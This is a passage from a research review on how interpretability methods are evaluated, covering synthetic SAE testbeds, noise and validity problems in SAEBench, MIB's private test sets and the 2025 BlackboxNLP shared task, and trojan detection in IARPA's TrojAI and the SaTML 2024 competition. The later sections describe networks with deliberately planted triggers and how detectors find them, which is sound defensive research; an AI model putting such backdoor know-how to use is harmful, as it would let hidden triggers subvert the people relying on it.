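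In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) found similar problems with newer models. They asked ten agents to find the SAE latent in Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT that best represented a given concept, such as Portuguese text. The agents wrote their own test sentences and never saw the ones used for scoring. In one case, Claude Opus 5 chose a latent that fired more strongly on its English test sentence (4.50) than on its Portuguese one (3.81). Other agents chose latents that did not fire on some of the hidden Portuguese sentences but did fire on an English one about a warranty. The agents were choosing latents, not designing SAEs, but the results show why an agent's own tests are not enough.

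### When the answer key is wrong

Synthetic testbeds have also shaped parameter decomposition, which looks for mechanisms in a network's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method that splits the weights into a sum of components, only a few of which should be needed for any one input. They tested it on three toy models, including Elhage and colleagues' model, and reported that it found the known mechanisms in all three with only small errors.

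A few months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) wrote in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that the method had worked on these models only within a very narrow range of settings. One setting was the number of components to use at a time, which a developer can work out for a toy model but usually not for a real one. Their new method learns which components each input needs, so it doesn't require that setting. They tested it on the same three toy models and two harder ones.

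One of the three original models did not work as it had seemed to. It had 50 neurons and had to apply ReLU to each of 100 inputs, most of them zero. If it had handled half the inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, its average error would have been 0.083. Its actual error was lower, which suggested that it was using superposition to compute more functions than it had neurons.

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to an unintended effect of the model's design. The model stored its inputs in slightly overlapping directions, so each input leaked into the others. The model did better than expected because its neurons were also correcting these leaks. When the researchers removed the leaks, the advantage disappeared. A model that had been trained with the leaks also lost its advantage as soon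 as it was trained without them.

*Compressed Computation* (2025), a separate study of a similar problem, credits Braun and colleagues with distinguishing compressed computation from computation in superposition, so Braun and colleagues may not have made the stronger claim. The new findings also do not prove that either decomposition method gave a wrong answer. But both methods had passed a test on a network that nobody fully understood, because the researchers knew what it was supposed to compute but not how it did so.

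In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repaired the testbed by removing the leaks and training the model on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. Suppose the model can either get one output right and another wrong by 1, or get both wrong by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so training on squares favors ignoring one output. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, which favors splitting the error between both outputs. The new model spread its error almost evenly over all 100 inputs, using five to seven neurons for each.

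Parameter decomposition has since moved beyond toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a later version to a language model with 67 million parameters, which the researchers still call small. They also searched for ablations that should be harmless but change the model's output as much as possible. After about 20 search steps, the output had changed moderately (a KL divergence of 0.83), but after 320 steps the divergence was 40.2. Toy models helped researchers develop a method that runs on a real language model, but researchers could not use them to determine how reliable it would be there.

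### Can a synthetic test rule a method out?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend synthetic data as an unusually easy test for SAEs. Every feature in SynthSAEBench is a linear direction, as SAEs assume, whereas some features in language models may not be. They argue that an SAE that fails on this benchmark is unlikely to work on a language model. They accept that success proves much less, and recommend using the benchmark to try out ideas quickly before testing the promising ones on language models. Because the features in synthetic data are known, researchers can also use it to check other scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* does this with an SAE that is perfect by construction.

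The argument holds only if the synthetic data is easier in every way that matters, and SynthSAEBench's data may not be. The researchers calculate that its features overlap more than trillions of random directions would at the width of a modern large language model. A method that fails because of this overlap might do better on a large model. In circuit discovery, exact edge activation patching showed such a reversal between a synthetic model and GPT-2 Small.

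A failure is more convincing if it persists when the synthetic data changes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, frequencies, strengths and hierarchy of the features, and Matching Pursuit still reconstructed well but had poor latents. It had shown the same weakness on language models. The standard SAE usually did badly, but it had the best MCC of all five designs when feature strengths varied widely. A developer who had tested it only on the default settings might have ruled it out too soon.

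## Can public benchmarks for sparse autoencoders tell an improvement from noise?

When Chanin tried Claude's changes on SAEBench, which he co-authored, he could not tell an improvement from noise. In May 2026, two months after that post, he published *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit that measures how noisy the benchmark is and whether its scores track SAE quality.

### What SAEBench measures

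Because good reconstruction does not guarantee good features, *SAEBench* also scores SAEs in several other ways. Each score is a stand-in for the unknown true features of a language model. Five matter here:

- Sparse probing takes a concept, such as "this text is in French", and finds the k latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without it. The score is the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses only those latents. A later version, sae-probes, has 113 datasets instead of five.
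- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that learned to recognise professions from biased data, for example data in which every doctor is a man. The benchmark switches off the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns. Suppose the biased classifier gets 60 per cent right on balanced data and an unbiased one gets 90 per cent. If the biased one reaches 75 per cent after the removal, the score is 15/30 = 0.5.
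- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier for each of several professions and switches off the N latents that matter most to one of them. The score is that classifier's loss of accuracy minus the average loss of the others.
- In automated interpretation, a language model describes a latent after reading texts that activate it. A language model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the latent, and the score is the share of correct predictions.
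- RAVEL tests whether latents can change one fact and leave others alone. Copying the values of certain latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model say that Paris is in Japan (the cause score) but still say that people there speak French (the isolation score). The main score, disentanglement, is the average of the two.

"SCR top-10" means SCR with N = 10, and likewise for TPP.

### The same SAE, scored five times

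All these evaluations involve some random choices, such as which latents the language model has to describe. Chanin measured the resulting noise by running each evaluation five times, with different random seeds, on one published SAE with about 65,000 latents for Google's Gemma-2-2B.

He then calculated how large the gap between two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, before a developer can conclude that one is better. If s is the standard deviation of a single score, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of s, he multiplied this by 2.78, from the t distribution, instead of the usual 1.96, which gives a threshold of 3.93s.

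| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest difference one run can resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
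| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

On TPP top-50, a new SAE would have to score almost twice as high as the old one before a single run of each could show an improvement. RAVEL disentanglement has a standard deviation of only 0.001, but the two scores it averages have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. This is possible only if one score falls by nearly as much as the other rises. If a developer reports only the cause score, a gain could be due to chance.

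The thresholds are only a rough guide, because the noise varies between SAEs. The standard deviation of SCR top-500 was 0.060 for an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and 0.007 for one trained on Llama-3.1-8B. The formula also assumes that the two SAEs' errors are independent. Using the same seed for both may make their errors positively correlated, in which case a smaller difference would be meaningful.

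Extra runs lower the threshold to about 2.3s with three runs of each SAE and 1.5s with five, according to Chanin's formula. His text gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't match the formula. With five runs, TPP top-50 could detect a difference of about 0.03.

Choosing among several SAEs makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer trains four equally good SAEs, all with a true TPP top-50 score of 0.094, scores each once, and keeps the best. On average, the best of four scores is 1.03 standard deviations too high, so her winner will score about 0.094 + 1.03 × 0.021 = 0.116, an apparent improvement of 23 per cent. She also can't use the threshold of 0.083 to compare her best and worst SAEs, because it is valid only for a pair chosen before seeing the scores. For the best and worst of four, a standard correction (Tukey's range test) raises the multiplier from 3.93 to 5.76 and the threshold to 0.121,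 which is more than the true score itself. With sae-probes at k = 5, the winner would score only 0.002 too high, and the corrected threshold would be 0.012.

### Training adds more noise

Training also depends on a random seed, and repeating the evaluation does not remove that variation. To measure it, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differ only in how many smaller sets of latents, from one to four, learn to reconstruct the activation at each step. He trained each variant with three seeds and scored it at regular checkpoints. For each of 34 metrics, he calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the choice of variant and how much from the seeds and checkpoints.

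The variant's share exceeded 20 per cent in fewer than one in 1,000 simulations of pure noise. The actual share exceeded 20 per cent for only seven of the 34 metrics. Four of these are basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the other three are sae-probes at k = 1, sae-probes at k = 5 and RAVEL disentanglement. For SCR top-10, the variant's share was 9 per cent.

Which metrics pass depends on the test. Chanin's simulation treats checkpoints as independent, although a lucky seed can raise the scores of every checkpoint in a run. Comparing the variation between variants with the variation between seeds avoids this problem. Under that test, both sae-probes scores still pass (p is about 0.01 or less), but RAVEL disentanglement no longer does (p is about 0.1). Some metrics that missed Chanin's threshold, such as TPP top-2, now pass.

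On nine metrics, including SCR top-10 and TPP top-10, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. If the winner for each seed were picked at random from the four variants, all three winners would differ 38 per cent of the time, or on about 13 of 34 metrics. Chanin acknowledges that the count of nine is therefore not separate evidence against the metrics. But if a developer trains each variant once and ranks them by SCR top-10, her choice of seed may decide which one wins.

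Even the more consistent metrics ranked the variants differently. With all three seeds, reconstruction error was lowest for the variant with one smaller set, while the sae-probes score at k = 5 was highest for the variant with two. The metrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.08 for these four similar variants, compared with 0.44 when Chanin tested four SAEs that differed much more.

A paper that reports a small gain from one training run per design therefore offers little evidence of progress. SAEBench advises training each design at several levels of sparsity, partly to rule out noise. This works fairly well because, if two designs are equally good and the runs are independent, the new one will win at all of six levels only once in 64 times.

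### Two scores that fall as training proceeds

Two of the four more varied SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, and two were BatchTopK SAEs, a simpler design that keeps only the strongest latents in each batch. Chanin trained them on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 points during training. Their top-500 SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, so barely trained SAEs scored higher than fully trained ones. TPP fell for all four SAEs whenever N was 50 or more. At N = 10, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

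Chanin treats a falling score as a sign that the metric is wrong. But the features may really have got worse, because training reduces reconstruction error, and Matching Pursuit showed that lower error can come with worse features. However, scores on sae-probes, sparse probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL disentanglement all rose during the same runs. SCR and TPP also did badly in a test where Chanin knew the right answer.

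### Do better SAEs get better scores?

For that test he trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. He left out automated interpretation, which needs real text, and RAVEL, which needs a real language model. He then checked whether SAEs with a higher MCC, whose latents point in more accurate directions, also got higher scores. For comparison, he added a perfect SAE whose latents match the first 4,096 features exactly.

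Sparse probing tracked MCC fairly well, with a correlation between 0.49 and 0.87 at k = 16, depending on the kind of concept. But on the simplest concepts, almost every trained SAE got more than 99 per cent right, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A developer could not use those concepts to tell a mediocre SAE from a good one.

TPP top-10 had almost no correlation with MCC (−0.03). SCR top-10 had a correlation of 0.65, but the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. At SCR top-500, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. Tuning an SAE for a high SCR score could therefore move it further from the true features, which would be metric exploitation.

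SCR may penalise good SAEs because it removes a fixed number of latents. The perfect SAE represents an unwanted feature with a single latent, so when the benchmark removes ten, the other nine may carry information that the classifier needs. In a worse SAE, more of the ten might represent the unwanted feature. This would explain why the correlation turns negative as the benchmark removes more latents, but Chanin did not test this explanation.

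Chanin also repeated the test on three variants of the synthetic model. The correlation between SCR top-10 and MCC was +0.90 when the features varied more in strength and −0.10 when they fired 1.5 times as often. He argues that noise in the choice of tasks cannot explain a difference this large. But each figure comes from only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks, and two unrelated rankings of five items correlate at 0.9 or more about 4 per cent of the time. The perfect SAE's low score is stronger evidence against SCR.

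SAEBench reported that hierarchical designs such as Matryoshka beat the others by 30 to 40 per cent on several metrics, particularly SCR and a test for feature absorption. (Absorption is a flaw in which a latent for "starts with S" fails to fire on some words because more specific latents cover them.) This is one of the paper's main findings, and noise in the evaluation is unlikely to explain a lead that large. On SCR top-20, Chanin's SAE scored 0.263, so a 30 per cent lead over it would be 0.079, which is above the threshold of about 0.031.

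A higher SCR score may not mean better features. Matryoshka SAEs have other support, since they were also best at matching when the known features fire in SynthSAEBench, and Chanin did not audit the absorption test. But in SAEBench, they did not show the same lead on SCR in Pythia-160M, a smaller language model.

### Scores that ignore half of the SAE

An SAE's encoder determines when each latent fires, and its decoder contains the latents' directions. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real SAE so that each latent got another latent's direction. The SAE's sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, its automated interpretation score stayed at 0.790, and its sparse probing score barely moved, because all three use only the encoder. SCR fell from 0.208 to −0.002 and RAVEL disentanglement from 0.697 to 0.290. So SCR and TPP, which Chanin advises researchers to avoid, can detect that every direction is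 wrong, but sae-probes, the most reliable score in the audit, cannot.

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested the scores with partly random SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained one kind with a frozen random decoder and another with a frozen random encoder. In a third, which they called soft-frozen, each latent's direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

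The best of these baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. The sparse probing gap of 0.03 is smaller than 0.035, the smallest difference that one run could detect at k = 1 in Chanin's audit. A developer who scored each SAE once might therefore fail to tell a fully trained SAE from a partly random one.

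However, most of the close matches came from the soft-frozen SAEs, which are far from random. A latent that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that direction. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAEs may therefore have learned many real features.

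The fully frozen SAEs did much worse on some tests. With 160 active latents, they explained 58 to 60 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for the fully trained SAE. They also did worse on RAVEL. In one comparison, an SAE with a frozen decoder matched the fully trained SAE on sparse probing, with both scoring 0.70, but sparse probing doesn't use the decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They propose that new designs be required to beat these baselines by a clear margin. A 0.01 gain over an older SAE on sparse probing is not evidence that a new SAE learned better features if an SAE with random directions scores just as well as the new one.

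### What changes an automated interpretation score?

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, July 2026) measured how much automated interpretation scores depend on the SAE and how much on the procedure. The study varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the language model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. It used four versions of the score on two language models. The SAE's design accounted for at most 11 per cent of the variation in scores, and in that case the collection of texts accounted for 50 per cent.

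This is consistent with the audit, where the score's standard deviation was only 0.5 per cent of its average, because Chanin averaged the score over 1,000 latents. If each latent's score varied by 0.1 from run to run, an average of 1,000 would vary by only 0.1/√1,000 = 0.003, close to the 0.004 he found. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that, for the version of the score most like SAEBench's, the average on one model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts, while individual latents' scores changed greatly. After a new random draw, the ten highest-scoring latents overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict.

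A paper can still compare two designs' averages if it uses the same procedure for both. Even when the choice of design explains little of the variation between individual latents, one design can have a clearly higher average over 1,000 latents. Averages from different papers are much harder to compare, because a difference may come from the texts. The study used one language model as the judge and one layer of each model, with at most 267 latents per condition, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

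A higher average is also only weak evidence of how useful an SAE is. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs and used their latents for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. The rank correlation between automated interpretation scores and steering performance was 0.30. In a random pair of these SAEs, the one with the higher interpretation score would steer better about 65 per cent of the time.

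Any faults in these scores can also spread to newer benchmarks. In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) scored SAEs by how their latents respond to pairs of contrasting stories, with a penalty based on sparsity. They treated SAEBench's interpretability scores as correct and chose the penalty size that made CE-Bench agree with them best. This raised the share of SAE pairs that both benchmarks ranked in the same order from 70.1 to 77.3 per cent. They had SAEBench scores for only 48 SAEs and used all of them to choose the penalty, so they could not test the choice on others. They tuned only one number, so they probably did not fit those 48 SAEs very closely. But if SAEBench ranks some SAEs wrongly, tuning CE-Bench to agree with it will tend to reproduce the mistake.

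### Which scores hold up?

Apart from reconstruction measures, sae-probes was the most reliable score that Chanin audited. On the four more varied SAEs, its scores differed between SAEs by 5.4 to 6.6 times as much as they fluctuated between checkpoints. This ratio was 2.8 to 4.2 for ordinary sparse probing and 1.8 for automated interpretation.

The larger number of datasets probably helps. If the noise in sparse probing came only from its datasets, using 113 instead of five would divide it by √(113/5) = 4.8. At k = 1, this would reduce the standard deviation from 0.009 to about 0.002, and the standard deviation for sae-probes was 0.001. But sae-probes also differs in using cross-validation to choose how strongly to limit its classifiers' weights, so the audit does not show how much each change contributed. The results from sae-probes are still unreliable at k = 16, where a different Matryoshka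 variant scored highest with each seed.

The audit's noise measurements cover SAEs from three families of language models, but all the training runs used Gemma-2-2B, and the ground-truth test used only one synthetic model and three variants of it. Chanin trained each of the more varied SAEs only once, and each Matryoshka variant had three seeds, the minimum for separating the sources of variation. The audit is direct evidence that some scores are unreliable, but only indirect evidence of overfitting, because it does not examine whether anyone tuned an SAE to SAEBench.

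More training runs would answer some of these questions, but they require a lot of GPU time. Each Matryoshka SAE took about three hours on an H100, a high-end GPU, and each of the longer runs took about 12. Scoring all the checkpoints took another 500 to 650 GPU-hours.

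## What does a private test set protect against?

A private test set prevents developers from running a benchmark as often as they like and keeping whatever scores best, as they can with SAEBench. Some benchmark organisers therefore withhold part of the data and score the entries themselves, as is done for MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues.

### How MIB withholds its test data

MIB has two tracks. In one, methods look for circuits. In the other, they look for the place where a model stores a particular variable, such as whether to carry a one when adding. Mueller and colleagues divided the data for each task into four parts:

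| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Science questions, easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| Science questions, hard | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

The second track also uses RAVEL, but the paper lists a single test set of 1,000 prompts for it instead of a public and a private one.

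An entry goes through four steps:

1. The developer runs her method on the training prompts.
2. She chooses its settings on the validation prompts and checks the result on the public test.
3. She uploads what her method found. For a circuit, this is either a score for every connection or nine circuits of fixed maximum sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the connections. For a variable, it is a function that converts activations into features, the inverse of that function, and a list of the features that hold the variable.
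4. The organisers test the upload on the private prompts and post the scores on a public leaderboard.

The private IOI prompts contain names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data. Mueller and colleagues divided 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places among the four parts of the data, with no overlap. A circuit that works only for certain names or sentences should therefore do worse on the private prompts.

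The private test sets for the other tasks are less secret. The arithmetic prompts put every pair of one- or two-digit numbers into six published templates, so a developer can generate all the private prompts, although she can't tell which ones are private. The science questions come from a dataset that has been public since 2018. Its original test sets have 2,376 easy and 1,172 hard questions, exactly twice as many as MIB's private ones, so she could probably identify the private questions by elimination, though only if she set out to do so.

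### What the private prompts can catch

Private prompts limit selection effects, as any fresh sample would, but they don't prevent metric exploitation. They also can't reveal whether a developer has tuned her method to a task or a model, because all the tasks and the four language models are public. She uploads only the circuit her method found, so the organisers never run the method itself on anything new. She can use different settings for each task and model, and the private prompts will test only whether each circuit works on new sentences.

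### What happened in the 2025 shared task?

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, based its 2025 competition on MIB. Three teams entered a total of eight methods for finding circuits, and a fourth team entered two for finding variables (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing circuit methods in three ways. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores that three versions of attribution patching give to each connection. Their sequential ensemble uses the scores from one version as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which connections to keep. Their hybrid averages the edge pruning scores with the three sets of attribution patching scores.

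The reported results cover both test sets, so readers can check whether the gains shrank. The table shows the average CPR (higher is better) for IOI in GPT-2 Small, IOI in Qwen-2.5 and multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5. The baseline is the version of EAP-IG that interpolates inputs.

| Method | Public test | Private test | Gain over baseline, public | Gain over baseline, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
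| Baseline | 1.55 | 1.59 | | |
| Sequential | 1.61 | 1.75 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Parallel | 1.63 | 1.59 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Hybrid | 1.76 | 1.83 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The hybrid's gain did not shrink on the private test set, so luck on the public prompts probably doesn't explain it. The public scores are less certain because Mondorf and colleagues could not precisely reproduce the baselines on the public set.

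The gain also depends on the metric. The hybrid and the baseline both averaged 0.03 on the private test by CMD, which measures how closely circuits match the full model. The hybrid's CPR on IOI in GPT-2 Small was 2.43, whereas a circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1. The hybrid's circuits favored the right name by a much larger margin than the model did.

Mondorf and colleagues tuned edge pruning with an automated search on the validation data to get a high CPR and a low CMD. The options they list allow 17,496 combinations of settings. The best settings differed between testbeds. On IOI, one of the learning rates was 0.03 for GPT-2 Small and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5. They acknowledge that their ensembles may not work as well on other benchmarks or models, and testing on MIB's private prompts can't show how well they would.

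Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues changed how scores are turned into a circuit. They recalculated each connection's score on resampled training data and removed connections whose effect kept switching between helpful and harmful. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for helpful connections and replaced the usual greedy selection with an optimisation procedure. In the tables by Arad and colleagues, this method has a higher CPR than the EAP-IG baseline in seven of the nine model-task combinations it covers.

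Two of those wins disappear when the baseline is also scored on the private test set. The tables describe all scores as private, but their baseline scores are identical to those in the original MIB paper, which Mondorf and colleagues treat as public. Using the private baseline scores that Mondorf and colleagues also report, the baseline ties with the edge-selection method at 1.89 on IOI in GPT-2 Small, and beats it by 1.73 to 1.71 in Qwen-2.5. Organisers therefore need to run the baselines on the private data too, or a small difference between the two test sets can look like progress.

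Most entries covered only a small part of the benchmark. The circuit track has 11 combinations of language model and task, but the organisers required only three. Of the five methods, the three ensembles and IPE each covered three combinations and the edge-selection method covered nine, so 34 of the 55 possible results are missing. Nobody submitted circuits for the difficult science questions or for the synthetic model, the only one with a known circuit. Arad and colleagues suggest that some teams may have lacked memory, time or GPUs. A method that works only on the three required combinations could have done well in this competition.

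### Finding a variable or calculating it

In the variable track, private data may not have protected against a more basic problem. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model carries the one when it adds 17 and 25. To test this, she runs the model on 17 + 25 and on 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. She converts the activations from both runs into features. In the first run, she replaces the value of the feature that supposedly holds the carry with its value from the second run, then converts the result back into an activation. If the feature holds the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such tests in which the model gives the expected answer.

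A featurizer is a function that converts activations into features. The baseline method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a linear featurizer that only rotates the space of activations. The fourth team added non-linear steps. Their simpler version squashes the features with a fixed curve, and the other adds a small neural network.

On RAVEL in Llama-3.1, the simpler version raised the average score for a city's country from 58 to 70 per cent, for its continent from 75 to 84, and for its language from 63 to 72. The version with the network scored almost the same. On the multiple-choice questions, neither version gained more than 4 points. On the carry, the simpler version scored 53 per cent and DAS scored 54.

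Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear featurizer may learn to calculate a variable that the model itself doesn't use. They cite Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), who prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that sufficiently flexible featurizers can match any network to any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions. In outline, the argument works like this for the carry:

1. Suppose the network never calculates a carry, but its activation is different for every pair of numbers.
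2. A flexible featurizer can then recognise the pair from the activation, work out the carry itself, and store it in a feature.
3. The researcher changes this feature from 1 to 0 and converts the features back into an activation.
4. The featurizer's inverse can return an activation that makes the network answer 32, as long as such an activation exists.
5. The network answers 32, and the test counts this as evidence that the network uses a carry.

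Linear featurizers avoid this problem because a rotation can't rearrange individual activations so freely. But if a network stores some variables non-linearly, a linear featurizer may miss them. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a featurizer should be.

They also showed that this can happen in practice. Their non-linear featurizers scored 100 per cent on IOI in language models with random weights, which have not learned any task. The featurizers also aligned the IOI algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task even after training. As training progressed, however, simpler featurizers were enough for a perfect score, so how flexible a featurizer needs to be may still reveal something about the model.

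A private test set would catch a featurizer that had memorised its training prompts, but not one that had learned a general rule. For example, a featurizer can calculate a carry by checking whether the last digits add up to ten or more, which works for every new pair of numbers. The score would go up on both public and private data, even though the researcher had learned nothing more about the model.

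It isn't clear whether this happened in the shared task. The neural network version is much more flexible than the simpler version but did no better on RAVEL, so flexibility alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Arad and colleagues also say that the network operates only during training. If the featurizer is therefore essentially linear at test time, Sutter and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to it. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. That is some reason to suspect any gain that depends on a non-linear featurizer.

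The team could also test the more flexible version on the carry, for which it submitted no result. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the models they tested may not use a carry at all, so a high score would be a warning sign. Another test would be to train the same featurizers on a copy of Llama-3.1 with random weights. If they scored 70 per cent for a city's country there too, their score on the real model would not be evidence of how it stores countries.

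### Hiding the model or the fault instead of the prompts

The US intelligence research agency IARPA set a harder test than MIB's in TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020. A trojan is a fault that someone deliberately puts into a network so that a particular trigger in the input causes a wrong output. Teams built detectors for trojans, and the evaluators tested them on data the teams could not see. They were testing the detection method itself, whereas MIB's organisers test a finished circuit from a model that the developer has already studied.

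*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a network's weights. It is fast and worked best on small models when there were other models to compare them with, but it became much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the trojan. It takes more computing, but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

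Techniques that worked on one type of model, such as image classifiers, often failed on another, such as language models, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them. The programme exposed this problem because it covered text, reinforcement learning, cybersecurity and large language models as well as images. Hidden image classifiers alone would not have exposed it.

Hidden test cases can also have a faulty answer key. Reese and colleagues found that networks can develop "natural" trojans without tampering, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. Attackers may be able to exploit these like planted ones. A detector that flags an untampered network with such a weakness has found a real problem, but an answer key that lists only planted trojans would count this as a false alarm.

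A competition for interpretability tools let entrants examine a network without telling them its faults. It grew out of a benchmark in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), for which Casper, Li and colleagues put 12 trojans into an image classifier. One trojan made the classifier label images that contained a fork as cicadas. They first tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network. Even on images that contained a trojan's trigger, such as the fork, most of the tools struggled to do better than a simple edge detector, which ignores the network.

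The same network had four more trojans whose triggers the organisers kept secret. Entrants knew which label each trojan produced and could use any means to work out the trigger. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, list their guesses:

| Entry | Spoon (label: lawn mower) | Carrot (label: drum) | Chair (label: coho salmon) | Potted plant (label: punching bag) |
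|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | correct | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | correct | correct | correct | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | correct | basket | correct | correct |
| TextCAVs | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| RFLA-Gen2 | correct | correct | correct | correct |

Some of the wrong guesses suggest how the tools failed. Boxing gloves go with punching bags, and a barrel looks like a drum, so SNAFUE may have found things that the network normally associates with the label instead of the trigger. Prototype Generation reportedly has a similar problem, in which strong natural features hide the weaker trace of a trojan. Both methods that found all four triggers could compare the network with a clean one, which helps filter out normal associations. A developer who inspects an unfamiliar model may not have a clean copy.

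These results can't rank the tools very precisely. A method that finds half of all such triggers would still find all four by luck one time in 16. RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs both got a perfect score on the secret trojans, even though RFLA-Gen2 set a new record on the 12 public ones and TextCAVs came third in the competition, according to *TextCAVs* (2024). *TextCAVs* also presents the tool's success as an example of interactive debugging, so some of the credit may belong to the person using it.

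The secret trojans also left out the hardest cases, since all four had ordinary objects as triggers. On the public trojans, several methods could help people find object triggers, but triggers based on an image's style, such as a wood-grain texture, remained difficult to find. A perfect score on the secret trojans is therefore no evidence that a method can find style triggers.

### Small, shared and expensive to run

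MIB's private test has only 50 multiple-choice questions. On these, Mondorf and colleagues' parallel ensemble had a CPR of 0.79, down from 0.99 on the public questions, while their sequential ensemble rose from 0.99 to 1.16. If the private questions had been harder, both should have fallen. The parallel ensemble's drop explains why its average gain vanished, but with so few questions, the lost gain may be noise rather than evidence of overfitting. On IOI, where each test set has 1,000 prompts, all four methods scored slightly higher on the private data in both models.

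The same problem affects the featurizers' gains of up to 4 points on these questions. An accuracy of 85 per cent measured on 50 independent questions has a standard error of 5 points. The real uncertainty may be smaller, because each score averages over several versions of each question and several layers, and all methods are tested on the same questions.

Developers also learn a little about the private data from each leaderboard score. For 20 entries fixed in advance, the bound for fixed lists allows an error of 0.06 with 1,000 test items but 0.26 with 50. The error could be larger if developers adjust each entry after seeing the last score. MIB also shows a separate score for each model and task, and Allouah and Duchi found that such detailed feedback makes a leaderboard easier to exploit. Little has probably leaked so far, since the shared task had only ten methods.

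In a small field, the people who know the private data may also want to compete. Dana Arad and Yaniv Nikankin helped create MIB's datasets and were both on the team that entered the edge-selection method. Nothing suggests that they used the private prompts, and their method did not beat the baseline's private scores on IOI. An organiser could avoid this overlap by having someone outside the competing teams write and hold the test data.

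Someone also has to run the evaluation and pay for it. For each entry, MIB's organisers may have to run nine circuits on every combination of model and task, and the models have up to 8 billion parameters. TrojAI had government funding and evaluation teams from four organisations.

The private IOI data is easy to replace because Mueller and colleagues generated its names and objects with ChatGPT and checked them by hand. New tasks take more work because each prompt also needs suitable altered versions. Mueller and colleagues call MIB a "living benchmark" that they intend to update, and in November 2025 Arad and colleagues wrote that the leaderboard would stay open for both tracks.

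## How varied does a set of tests need to be?

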